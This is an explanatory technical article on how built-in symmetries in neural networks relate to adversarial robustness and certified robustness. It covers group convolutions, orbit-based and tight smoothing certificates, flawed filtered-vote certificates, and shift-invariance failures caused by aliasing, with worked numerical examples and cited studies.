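# Symmetry as a defence in neural networks: what equivariant architectures do and do not protect against

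## What does it mean to build a symmetry into a neural network?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, whose values are set by training on examples. In an equivariant network, the designers tie some of the weights together before training. A chosen transformation of the input, such as rotating a picture or reordering a list, then changes the output in a known way, whatever values the weights take after training. If the output doesn't change at all, the network is invariant. Ordinary image-recognition networks already have this kind of symmetry for shifts. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, extended it to rotations and reflections so that networks could learn more from the same number of examples. Other researchers have since proposed the same constraint as a defence against inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes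 and against attempts to extract private data from a model.

The security case depends on the symmetry being built in. A network that has only been trained on many rotated images may still fail to treat a new one the same way. A built-in symmetry follows from the arithmetic of the layers, and a 3 by 3 image is enough to show how.

### Four quarter-turns of a small image

A square image of nine pixels can be left alone or turned counterclockwise by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Doing any two of these in succession has the same effect as doing one of the four (turning by 90 degrees and then 270 is the same as leaving the image alone), and each can be undone by one of the four. A set of transformations with these properties is called a group. *Recent developments in geometric machine learning* (Jegelka and Tahmasebi, 2025) gives the formal conditions: combining two members yields a member, the result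 of a longer combination doesn't depend on how it is bracketed, one member does nothing, and every member has an inverse.

The orbit of an image is the set of all versions that the group produces from it. Here is an image x with the rest of its orbit:

```
  x          90°         180°        270°
5 2 1       1 2 1       1 3 0       0 1 5
1 0 2       2 0 3       2 0 1       3 0 2
0 3 1       5 1 0       1 2 5       1 2 1
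```

All four differ, so only the transformation that does nothing leaves x unchanged. Other images have more symmetry. A vertical bar looks the same after a half-turn, and a plus sign looks the same after any number of quarter-turns. The stabiliser of an image is the set of transformations in the group that leave it unchanged. It contains one transformation for x, two for the bar and four for the plus sign. The bar's orbit therefore has two members, a vertical bar and a horizontal one, and the plus sign's orbit contains only the plus sign. For a finite group, the size of the orbit times the size of the stabiliser equals the size of the group.

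Let f be any function of the image and g any member of the group. The function is invariant if f(gx) = f(x). Total brightness is invariant, since it is 15 for all four images above. The function is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x), which means that transforming the image and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming. Doubling every pixel is equivariant, because the picture is the same whether it is turned before or after the doubling. The output need not be an image. Cohen and Welling's definition allows the output transformation to take a different form from the input transformation, as long as the two sets of transformations combine in the same way. For instance, turning the input might move four output numbers one place along a list. Invariance is the special case in which the output transformation does nothing.

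### One filter in every position, then in every orientation

Most image networks are built from convolutions. A convolution takes a small grid of weights, called a filter, lays it over each position of the image, multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. Because it uses the same weights at every position, shifting the input shifts the output. For example, suppose a filter subtracts each pixel in a row from its right-hand neighbour. If the row is 0 1 3 0 0 0, the output is 1 2 −3 0 0. If the row is shifted one place to the right, to 0 0 1 3 0 0, the output becomes 0 1 2 −3 0, which is the same pattern one place along. This filter has two weights, whereas a layer without weight sharing would have 30 between the six inputs and five outputs, and nothing would make it respond the same way at different positions. Cohen and Welling prove that convolutions have this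 property in general, using one change of variable in the sum, and add that it holds only up to effects at the image's edge. Practical networks break it in other ways too.

Quarter-turns are a different matter. Take a filter that adds the top-left pixel to its two neighbours:

```
1 1 0
1 0 0
0 0 0
```

On x, the filter gives 5 + 2 + 1 = 8. On x rotated by 90 degrees, it gives 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. So nothing in the design of an ordinary convolution makes it treat a picture and its rotated copy alike. A group convolution builds this in by applying the same filter in all four orientations and keeping all four results.

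| Input | Filter upright | Filter at 90° | Filter at 180° | Filter at 270° | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| x turned 90° | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| x turned 180° | 6 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| x turned 270° | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

Each quarter-turn of the input moves the four responses one place to the right, with the last one wrapping round to the front, so the list of responses is equivariant. Its largest entry and its sum, 23, stay the same, so they are invariant. Reducing the list to one such number is called pooling over orientations. The rows would still cycle with any other nine numbers in the filter, which is what it means for a symmetry to hold for every setting of the weights.

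On a full image the filter visits every position in every orientation. In the notation of Cohen and Welling, with f now standing for the image, ψ for the filter and y for a pixel position, the response is

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y),

where g is a shift combined with a quarter-turn. In words: move the filter by g, multiply, add. If g runs over shifts alone, the formula is the ordinary convolution again. With quarter-turns included, the layer produces four maps instead of one, and turning the image turns each map and also hands it on to the next orientation's slot. Filters in later layers span all four maps and follow the same rule. The steps between convolutions have to respect the symmetry as well. A function that acts on each number separately does so automatically, while an added constant does so only if all four orientations share it. A stack of equivariant layers is then equivariant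 as a whole.

Pooling over orientations leaves a separate value at each position, so the resulting map still rotates with the image. A classifier whose output should not depend on the image's orientation needs to pool over positions too. Some tasks need the map that rotates. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018), on networks for microscope images of tissue, distinguishes classification, which needs an invariant output, from segmentation, which labels regions of the image and needs an output that rotates with it.

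A network's accuracy depends on where it pools over orientations. Cohen and Welling trained three networks on handwritten digits rotated by random angles. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 5.03% of the test digits. A network that pooled over orientations after every layer misclassified 3.21%, and one that kept the orientations separate until after the last convolution misclassified 2.28%, with roughly as many weights as the ordinary network. Their explanation is that early pooling discards the relative orientation of parts. If the output of each stroke detector no longer depends on the stroke's orientation, later layers cannot detect whether the strokes are arranged correctly. For this reason, most designs keep their internal layers equivariant and, if they become invariant at all, do so only at the end.

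*On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (Navarro and Wilkinson, 2026) states the constraint more generally, in terms of a layer's weight matrix W. For every transformation in the group, multiplying by W and then transforming must give the same result as transforming and then multiplying by W. This forces certain weights to be equal. A layer from nine pixels to nine pixels has 81 weights. The quarter-turns group 80 of them into sets of four equal weights and leave the centre-to-centre weight on its own, so 21 free values remain. Larger groups leave fewer free values. For a list of items under all possible reorderings, Jegelka and Tahmasebi show that only two free coefficients remain, one that multiplies each item and one that multiplies the sum of all items.

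### Other routes to the same symmetry

Tying weights is one method among several. A designer can also take any network, run it on every transformed version of the input and average the outputs. This is exactly invariant, but the number of runs grows with the size of the group, from four for quarter-turns to over three million for the reorderings of ten items. It takes less computation to move each input to a standard pose first, for example by sorting a list before passing it to the network. However, a small change in the input can then cause a sudden jump in the standard pose. Jegelka and Tahmasebi give the case of points with two coordinates, sorted by the first. If two points nearly tie, a change of 0.01 in one coordinate swaps their places, and the network receives a very different input. They report that no continuous standard pose exists for reordering points with two or more coordinates,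 which is a drawback in a defence against small changes. The remaining method, data augmentation, leaves the architecture unchanged and trains the network on transformed copies of the examples.

Augmentation does not guarantee symmetry, because even a network that has learned the symmetry perfectly on its training data may violate it on new data, as Navarro and Wilkinson point out. How much this matters in practice is less clear. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) reviews mixed findings: Quiroga and colleagues saw no advantage for equivariant networks in image classification, while Gerken and colleagues found that such networks clearly beat augmented ones at segmenting images on a sphere. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) describes a small experiment that separates the effect of training on rotated copies from that of averaging outputs over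 rotations at test time. The task was to label points on a ring whose labels repeat at regular angles. A network trained on rotated copies but run once per test point failed to reach 80% accuracy where the invariant network succeeded. When the same trained network also averaged its outputs over the rotations at test time, it matched the invariant one exactly. This match follows almost by construction, because training had already averaged the same outputs, but it shows that the guarantee came from the averaging. Adly also found that averaging over the wrong angles did worse than imposing no symmetry. The study is exploratory, by one author and on a two-dimensional toy problem.

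### Self-attention and the order of tokens

Language models have a symmetry that few people set out to give them. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a list of numbers. Its central operation, self-attention, scores every pair of tokens for relevance and replaces each token's numbers with a weighted mix drawn from all of them. The scores depend on what the tokens are, not on their positions. Reordering the tokens reorders the rows and columns of the score table in the same way, so the outputs are reordered too but otherwise unchanged. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) states the theorem that self-attention without position information is equivariant to permutations (reorderings). Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, prove it for a whole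 block of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

Such a network treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same input in a different order, and gives "dog" the same representation in both. Designers therefore add position encodings, extra numbers that mark each token's place, and Yun and colleagues show that trainable encodings remove the restriction completely. Models that write text from left to right also use masking, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier ones, and *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that this masking breaks equivariance to reordering even without position encodings.

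### Four kinds of attacker

The best-studied attacker adds a small change to the input to make the network err. The change's size, measured by a norm, must stay within a limit ε. Under the most common norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the direction that increases the network's error for each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and, after each, brings the result back within the limit. Such changes work because their effects add up. If a unit sums n inputs with weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can shift the sum by εmn, and an image has many thousands of inputs. On images of handwritten digits with pixel values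 from 0 to 1, FGSM with ε = 0.25 made one network in the 2014 paper misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

A second attacker rotates, shifts or rescales the input. A person may hardly notice the change, but it can alter pixel values greatly. Turning x by 90 degrees changes its bottom-left pixel from 0 to 5, the whole brightness range, so a limit on pixel changes does not cover this attacker. A built-in symmetry applies directly to such an attack if the transformation belongs to the group.

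The other two attackers want to recover data rather than cause wrong answers. One reads a model's weights or its gradients, which are the corrections to the weights that a training step computes from particular examples. When several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records, for example, they send gradients between machines, and whoever receives them can try to reconstruct the records. The other attacker reads intermediate features, the numbers that pass between layers. These are exposed when, for instance, a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the result to a company's server for the rest. Symmetry might help against these attackers in two ways. An invariant output is the same for every input in an orbit, so it hides which of them went in. With an equivariant network, a user could also apply a secret transformation to the data, let the server compute on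 the transformed version, and undo the transformation on the result.

### What a defence by architecture hopes to save

The standard defence against small perturbations is adversarial training, which attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answers on the altered inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulate this as choosing the weights that minimise the average loss, where the loss for each example is the largest that any allowed perturbation can cause. PGD approximates this maximum. With a simpler version of adversarial training that uses FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the 89.4% error rate to 17.9%.

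Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. Ten PGD steps add ten gradient computations for each training example, and Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than ordinary ones. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) add that adversarial training can lower accuracy on unaltered inputs and often protects only against the types of attack used in training. They propose building rotation- and scale-equivariant layers into a standard network instead of training on adversarial examples.

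Once the designer has chosen the layers, the symmetry holds even on inputs unlike those in the training data. But the proof covers only the transformations in the group, and a small pixel perturbation is rarely one of those. In the example above, raising each of the three pixels that produced the 8 by 0.1 gives 8.3 for all four orientations of the image. Wang and colleagues still expect the constraint to make networks less sensitive to such changes, by smoothing how the output varies with the input, but this effect is not guaranteed by the symmetry and has to be measured.

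## What exactly does an invariance guarantee promise?

Suppose a network satisfies f(gx) = f(x) for every input x, every transformation g in the group and every setting of the weights. Then an attacker who can only apply transformations from the group cannot change the network's output, because f(gx) equals f(x) whichever g the attacker picks. This holds even if the attacker knows the weights and can try every transformation in the group.

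Experiments can test an invariance guarantee. If a network invariant to quarter-turns classifies 95% of test images correctly, it will still classify exactly 95% correctly after an attacker turns each image to whichever of the four orientations is worst for the network.

Invariance does not make predictions correct, so the 5% of errors remain. A network that labels every image "cat" is invariant to every transformation. If an invariant network mislabels one image, it gives the same wrong label to the whole orbit. The group also has to suit the task. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) points out that ignoring rotation may be desirable when outlining cell nuclei but not when reading handwritten digits, where the network would wrongly treat a 6 and a 9 as equal.

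The guarantee does not cover transformations outside the group either. If the group contains only quarter-turns, an attacker can still turn the image by 10 degrees. Turning it by 100 degrees has the same effect on the output as turning it by 10, because the two differ by a quarter-turn. The attacker therefore has only a quarter of the angles to search, but any turn in that range may change the output.

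*Certified geometric robustness* (2026) deals with such angles differently. Its method takes a single image and a range of rotations, shifts, shears or scalings, and tries to prove that no transformation in the range changes the prediction. The calculation includes interpolation, which computes new pixel values when a rotated pixel lands between grid positions. Each image needs a separate proof, unlike a built-in symmetry, which covers all images.

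Finally, the guarantee does not cover inputs that are close to the orbit but not on it, as in the earlier example of three brightened pixels. In *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026) tested ten networks that classify point clouds, sets of points in space such as a laser scanner produces. For each network they measured how far its embedding, the list of numbers it computes to summarise an object, drifted as a disturbance grew. On ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects, they increased a rotation from 80 to 120 degrees. The embedding of RIConv, which is rotation-invariant by design, drifted by −0.0003, indistinguishable from zero, while that of PointNet, an ordinary network, drifted by 0.259. When they increased the random noise in the points' positions from a standard deviation of 0.005 to 0.05, RIConv drifted by 0.447 and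 PointNet by 0.143. The three rotation-invariant networks were among the least stable under noise on four of the five datasets. A rotation-equivariant version of PointNet also drifted more under noise than PointNet itself on four of the five.

The noise in these tests was random, not chosen by an attacker, and a drifting embedding need not change the label. The accuracy results were more mixed. On a benchmark with 15 types of corruption, including rotation, the invariant network RIConv++ came third of the ten, classifying 77.5% of objects correctly against 80.6% for the best. Chowdhury and colleagues then retrained every network to give similar embeddings for clean and disturbed copies of an object, and RIConv++ tied for first place at 82.3%. Invariant networks therefore need not be sensitive to noise, but invariance doesn't prevent that sensitivity.

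### Carrying a certificate around the orbit

Protecting inputs off the orbit requires a robustness certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation of a stated kind and size changes the prediction on a given input x. Typically, the proof covers all inputs less than some distance r from x. If the network is also invariant, and the transformations in the group preserve distances, the certificate holds with the same radius r around every point of the orbit. Rotations of a point cloud, reflections, shifts and reorderings all preserve distances.

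To prove this, let z be any input closer than r to gx. Applying g⁻¹ takes gx to x and z to g⁻¹z without changing distances, so g⁻¹z is closer than r to x. The certificate then gives f(g⁻¹z) = f(x). Invariance gives f(z) = f(g⁻¹z), so f(z) = f(x).

Consider a network that takes a pair of numbers and ignores their order. An attacker replaces the original input, (1, 5), with (5.1, 0.9). The two inputs differ by 4.1 in each place, so the distance between them is √(4.1² + 4.1²), or about 5.80. Swapping the attacker's numbers gives (0.9, 5.1), which differs from the original by only 0.1 in each place, a distance of about 0.14. A certificate with radius 0.2 at (1, 5) therefore covers the attacker's input, even though that input lies 29 times that radius away. The certified region consists of two discs, centred on (1, 5) and (5, 1).

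*Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) calls this an orbit-based certificate and states it for certified regions of any shape. If the prediction is constant on a region, it is also constant on every transformed copy of that region. The group does not have to preserve distances, but if it doesn't, the copies can differ in size from the original. For example, doubling every coordinate turns a ball of radius r around x into a ball of radius 2r around 2x.

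The argument adds copies of the original ball without enlarging it. Attacks carry over in the same way. If changing (1, 5) to (1.3, 5) flips the prediction, then changing (5, 1) to (5, 1.3) flips it too. The CLEVER score estimates how large a perturbation must be to change a prediction. The same reasoning explains why, as Wang and colleagues argue, this score is the same at every point in an orbit.

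### When the right answer should move with the input

So far the output has been a label that should stay the same. In tasks such as segmentation, the output should transform with the input, and the usual definition of robustness, that every small change to the input causes at most a small change to the output, fails. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann show that the definition's conditions on the input change and the output change both need revising.

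The input half is a problem because a large numerical change may leave the underlying object unchanged. A graph, meaning a network of nodes joined by links, is usually stored as a table of zeros and ones with a row and a column for each node. Renumbering the nodes can alter much of the table without changing the graph. Raising the limit on perturbations enough to include every renumbered copy doesn't solve the problem, because it would also include graphs that really are different.

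Schuchardt and colleagues set three requirements for a better distance. Transforming the perturbed input must not change its distance from the original. No two inputs may end up farther apart than under the ordinary distance d. Subject to these conditions, the new distance must be as large as possible, since otherwise a distance of zero between all inputs would qualify. Exactly one distance meets all three requirements:

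d̂(x, x′) = the smallest value of d(x, gx′) over all g in the group.

Any distance that meets the first two requirements is at most d(x, gx′) for every g, so it cannot exceed the smallest of these values. The smallest value also meets both requirements. This smallest value, d̂, is the distance that remains after aligning one input with the other as well as the group allows. The 0.14 in the example of the pairs is a distance of this kind. For graphs, d̂ is the graph edit distance, the fewest links one must add or remove to turn one graph into a renumbered copy of the other.

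As for the output half, suppose a network predicts the path of a moving object from drone footage. When the drone turns, the predicted path should turn in the picture. If robustness required the path to stay put, even a perfect predictor would count as fragile. Aligning the outputs as well as possible before comparing them would be too lenient, because a network that turned the path by 180 degrees when the footage turned by 90 would pass. The solution of Schuchardt and colleagues is to undo, on the output, the particular transformation that acted on the input. A prediction f(x) is robust in their sense if

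d_out(f(x), g⁻¹f(gx′)) ≤ δ for every g in the group and every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here d_out measures the distance between outputs, and δ is the largest acceptable change. Suppose the original prediction is a movement of 3 metres to the right, written (3, 0). The attacker alters the footage slightly and turns it 90 degrees counterclockwise, and the network predicts (0.1, 3). Compared directly, the two predictions are about 4.2 metres apart. Turning the second one back gives (3, −0.1), which is 0.1 metres from the first.

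This definition refers to the task's symmetry, so it applies to any network, equivariant or not. If the group contains only the transformation that does nothing, it reduces to the usual definition. If ε is zero, this definition measures only how far the network is from being equivariant around x.

For an equivariant network, g⁻¹f(gx′) equals f(x′), so g drops out of the condition and the network meets the new definition exactly when it meets the old one. The new distance can be very hard to calculate. Even deciding whether two graphs lie within a given edit distance is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. An equivariant network makes this calculation unnecessary, because an ordinary certificate about the table of zeros and ones is also a certificate about edit distance. However, an equivariant network that fails under ordinary small perturbations also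 fails the new definition.

### Adding noise without losing the symmetry

In 2023 Schuchardt and colleagues knew of no specialised procedure for computing ordinary certificates for networks with continuous symmetries such as rotation, so they used randomized smoothing, which needs no knowledge of a network's internals. This method makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority answer. Two nearby inputs produce largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so the votes for them cannot differ by much.

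With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, there is an exact formula for how much they can differ. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label. The certified radius is

r = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.8, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.84 and the radius is 0.42. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives a version that also uses the runner-up's share of the votes. If the runner-up has only 0.1, because several labels divide the remaining votes, the radius rises to 0.53.

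Such a certificate applies to the voting procedure, not to the original network run once. In practice a program estimates p from a sample, so the certificate holds with a stated probability, often 99.9%. The formula also assumes a worst-case network. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes it as a lower bound on the vote for the original label anywhere within the radius, so a failure to certify an input doesn't show that an attack exists. Certificates that don't rely on smoothing can be loose too. In an example from Schuchardt and colleagues, which used graph networks on Cora-ML, a dataset of linked research papers, one such method could certify changes up to an edit distance of 10, while a more precise one reached beyond 50.

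Smoothing an equivariant network can break its equivariance. Suppose the network that ignores the order of a pair receives noise with standard deviation 0.1 on the first number and 1 on the second. Swapping the numbers changes which one gets more noise, which may change the vote. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that smoothing preserves the symmetry if the noise and the rule for combining the outputs are both compatible with it. For the noise, this means that transforming an input and then adding noise must give the same distribution as adding noise and then transforming. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every coordinate satisfies this for rotations, reflections, shifts and reorderings of a point cloud, and for quarter-turns of a square image, which only rearrange the pixels.

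The rule for combining outputs depends on what the network produces:

| Rule | Symmetries it preserves | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Reorderings of the outputs; invariance of a single label | Labels |
| Average | Reorderings, rotations, shifts, scaling | Numbers, if the outputs have known bounds |
| Median of each coordinate | Reorderings, scaling of each coordinate | Numbers, even without bounds |
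| Centre of the smallest ball that holds at least half the outputs | Any transformation that preserves distances between outputs | Outputs with a suitable distance |

Taking the median of each coordinate does not preserve rotation equivariance. For example, the outputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a median point of (0, 0). Rotating the outputs counterclockwise by 45 degrees moves them to (0, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), whose median point is (0, 0.71). Rotating the original median point would have left it at (0, 0).

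Schuchardt and colleagues first tried their method on point clouds from ModelNet40, where the order of the points doesn't matter. With noise of σ = 0.05, smoothed versions of PointNet and DGCNN, another standard network, classified 88% and 90.4% of objects correctly. With σ = 0.25, which permits larger radii, accuracy fell to 75.5% and 79.9%. Over this range of noise, they could certify some predictions against perturbations of up to 0.8, measured after matching the points as closely as possible. The method can also use other ordinary certificates, and smoothing was not always the strongest option. 3DVerifier, which is specialised for PointNet, had already certified an average radius of 0.959 for perturbations measured in the usual way. Because PointNet ignores the order of its points, the same figure holds after best matching. Unlike smoothing, 3DVerifier cannot handle DGCNN.

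A second experiment concerned the forces on a molecule's atoms. These forces rotate when the molecule does. On MD17, a collection of eight molecular datasets, a network called DimeNet++ had average errors between 0.19 and 0.74 kcal/mol/Å. For perturbations of up to 2 femtometres, the certified limits on how far its predictions could move were on average 2 to 13 times smaller than those errors. Two femtometres is one fifty-thousandth of an ångström, and neighbouring atoms in a molecule are roughly an ångström apart. Schuchardt and colleagues say they are mainly concerned here with measurement error and errors from earlier simulation steps, not malicious attacks.

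They repeated the test with two other networks with the same symmetries. SphereNet predicted the forces more accurately than SchNet, but its certified limits ranged from 0.35 to 1.61 kcal/mol/Å, against 0.04 to 0.12 for SchNet. Networks with identical symmetry guarantees can evidently differ by a factor of ten in what can be proved about small perturbations. These figures describe the certificates, so the true gap between the networks could be smaller or larger.

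For graphs, the method lets a user give different weights to different edits. On Citeseer, another dataset of linked documents, Schuchardt and colleagues let the attacker change node attributes up to a total weight of 25. When adding an attribute had a weight of 1, 6.6% of predictions were correct and certified. When it had a weight of 4, 23.4% were. The increase comes from weakening the attacker, who can now make only six additions instead of 25, and not from symmetry. Raising the weight of deletions had no noticeable effect, which suggests that additions are the more effective attack on these networks.

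### How much can invariance add to a certificate?

An orbit-based certificate takes a ball that another method has certified and copies it around the orbit. That method calculates the radius without using the invariance, so the radius may be smaller than necessary. Schuchardt and Günnemann asked what the best possible certificate would be if we knew only the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label and the group under which the network is invariant. They call this a tight certificate.

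To find it, they consider every classifier consistent with both facts and look for the one that an attack damages most. If even that classifier gives the original label more than half the vote, the real network does too. Without the invariance, the worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack. Adding the invariance rules out some classifiers, so the worst case cannot get worse.

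For shifts of a whole point cloud, the orbit-based certificate is the best possible, because a flat boundary can already be shift-invariant, so requiring invariance does not rule out a classifier as bad as before. Applying the certificate means subtracting the average displacement from each point's displacement and comparing the size of what is left with r. For example, if two points on a line move by 3 and 3.2, the total perturbation has size 4.39. Subtracting the average displacement of 3.1 leaves −0.1 and 0.1, a perturbation of size 0.14. The certificate does not limit how far the cloud moves as a whole, so the certified region extends to infinity.

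Rotation is different. Consider a single point in the plane. A rotation-invariant classifier can depend only on the point's distance from the origin, so its boundaries are circles, and a flat boundary is impossible. The worst remaining classifier does less damage, and Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that the tight certificate is strictly stronger than the orbit-based one unless the perturbed input is itself a rotation of the original. (For a pure rotation, no certificate is necessary.)

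The tight certificate's advantage depends on the size of the data relative to the noise. In one example, σ is 0.5, the winning label has a share of 0.8 and the attacker stretches the point cloud without rotating it. There is no rotation to remove, so the orbit-based certificate gives the same radius as ordinary smoothing, about 0.4. The tight certificate gives 0.73. But the cloud has a norm of only 0.01, one fiftieth of σ, and the advantage shrinks as the norm grows. The single point in the plane illustrates why. Far from the origin, a small piece of a circle is nearly straight, so having to give every point on a circle the same label hardly restricts the worst classifier.

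Real data falls at the end of the range where tight certificates have little advantage over orbit-based ones. Schuchardt and Günnemann tested smoothed versions of PointNet and DGCNN, made invariant to rotations and shifts, on ModelNet40 and on handwritten digits converted to two-dimensional point clouds. The noise levels that kept accuracy above 50% were small compared with the average norm of the test clouds, which was 19.17 for ModelNet40 and 10.67 for the digits. When they stretched the digits, with σ = 0.15, the two kinds of certificate gave similar results.

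The clearest gain over ordinary smoothing came when the attack included a rotation. Schuchardt and Günnemann added random perturbations of size 0.1 to the test clouds, rotated the results by up to 10 degrees, and measured the share of predictions that were both correct and provably unchanged. They also set σ to 0.1. With ordinary smoothing, this share fell close to zero at 2 degrees, a rotation that moves an average digit cloud by about 0.37, nearly four times σ. With either invariance-aware certificate, the share hardly changed with the angle. The tight certificate, estimated conservatively, certified no sample that the orbit-based certificate could not.

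The simple method is nearly as good in practice and applies more widely. The tight certificate for rotations requires additional sampling in two dimensions and numerical integration in three, and Schuchardt and Günnemann did not derive one for reflections or reorderings. The gain is also limited to perturbations that contain a transformation from the group. For other perturbations, the orbit-based certificate adds nothing to the original ball, which is small. In the rotation test, perturbations of size 0.1 are about 1% of the norm of an average digit cloud and 0.5% for ModelNet40.

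### Newer certificates, and one way to get the radius wrong

Several certificates from 2025 and 2026 obtain their radii from properties other than symmetry. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build image networks whose output never moves farther than the input does. If the winning label's score leads the runner-up's by m, no perturbation smaller than m/√2 can change the prediction. This certificate holds with certainty and requires no noise or voting. They scaled the design to between one and two billion weights on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and report gains of up to 8% in certified accuracy over earlier networks of this kind. If such a network were also exactly invariant to quarter-turns, each certified ball would extend to all four orientations of the image.

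*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) proposes FreqCert, a method for point clouds. FreqCert links each point to its nearest neighbours and uses this graph to separate the object's overall shape from its fine detail. It then draws several smaller clouds, each concentrated in a different band between coarse and fine, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. The certificate limits how far each point may move. Zhou and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than existing methods on ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, a dataset of scanned indoor objects.

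Zhou and colleagues describe FreqCert as, to their knowledge, the first certification framework for point clouds under continuous perturbations of this sort. The smoothing certificates of 2022 and 2023 already covered such perturbations, though they limit the combined movement of all points rather than the movement of each one. Zhou and colleagues object that smoothing is unreliable because moving a point slightly can change its neighbours or alter preprocessing steps such as the removal of outliers. However, the proof behind smoothing allows for this, provided the noise is added before those steps. Everything after the noise, including an abrupt change of neighbours, counts as part of the classifier, and the formula holds for any classifier.

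Changing the voting procedure is more dangerous. Some systems discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that using a label's share of the remaining votes as p in the usual formula can give a false certificate. If a system discards 90% of the copies and one label wins 90% of the rest, the formula uses p = 0.9, even though only 9% of all the copies were both kept and given that label.

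Their smallest counterexample uses a single number as input and noise with σ = 1. The system discards every noisy copy between −1 and 1, then labels the others by their sign. At the input −0.1, the negative label gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the majority changes at zero, which is 0.1 away. An attacker can therefore flip the label by moving the input to 0.01, a shift of 0.11 that falls within the supposedly safe radius.

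Khilji and colleagues also found real cases of this error when they examined *AuditVotes* (2025), a certification method for graph networks that uses a confidence filter. They verified that labels changed inside radii calculated from the filtered votes. Combining such a radius with an invariance would repeat the error at every point of the orbit. Keeping the discarded copies in the total when calculating each label's share corrects the error without changing the classifier or requiring additional runs of the network. In the one-number example, this gives a radius of exactly 0.1. Filtering is harmless if the set of inputs it keeps is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The set in the example is not convex because it has a gap in the middle.

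## Does a real network have the symmetry it was designed to have?

Ordinary image networks are not invariant to shifts, although their convolutions are equivariant to them. The main cause is the layers between the convolutions. Most networks shrink the image several times, because smaller maps take less computation and let each later filter cover more of the scene. Shrinking keeps some positions and discards the rest, and what survives depends on how the object lines up with the pixel grid. This breaks the symmetry even before training, so a correct proof that convolutions are equivariant does not guarantee that the whole network is invariant.

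In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) uses max-pooling to illustrate the problem. This common layer shrinks its input by dividing it into blocks and keeping the largest value in each. Pooling in pairs turns the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 into 0 1 0 1. If the row moves one place to the left, with the first value wrapping round to the end, it becomes 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0, and pooling gives 1 1 1 1. The average of the output doubles from 0.5 to 1, so averaging over positions at the end of the network does not remove the difference.

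Max-pooling combines two steps, and only the second breaks equivariance. The first step takes the larger value of every neighbouring pair, including overlapping pairs, which gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. The second step, subsampling, keeps every other value, so it returns 0 1 0 1 or 1 1 1 1 depending on where it starts.

A shift by two places is harmless here because the same values stay on the kept positions. But each further halving doubles the smallest shift that the network handles exactly, so after five halvings it handles only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels exactly. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts when a network shrinks its input by a factor of 60 in each direction.

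Engineers call this effect aliasing. If samples are too far apart to record a rapid variation, it appears as a slower one, which is why wheels in films can seem to turn backwards. A row that alternates 0 1 0 1 becomes all zeros or all ones when a layer keeps every second value. By the sampling theorem, samples must come at least twice as often as the fastest variation in the signal to avoid aliasing. Azulay and Weiss prove that if a layer's output meets this condition, the sum of the values left after subsampling is the same for every shift. A network could therefore shrink its images and still be invariant, but standard designs do nothing to meet the condition.

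### How often one pixel changes the answer

Azulay and Weiss tested six trained networks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet. In one test, they shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black square and moved it by one pixel. The predicted label changed for up to 30% of the images. In a gentler test, they cropped a square from each photograph and moved the crop by one pixel. For the five networks with published figures, the label changed between 5% and 14% of the time. In both tests, they applied a fixed one-pixel change that a person would not notice, without searching for a harmful shift.

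The instability grew with depth. When Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the output of early layers, one-pixel shifts changed fewer than 5% of the labels, and the share rose for later layers. All these networks were trained on randomly shifted crops, which made them stable on photographs like those in the training set, with the subject large and central, but helped much less on unusual ones.

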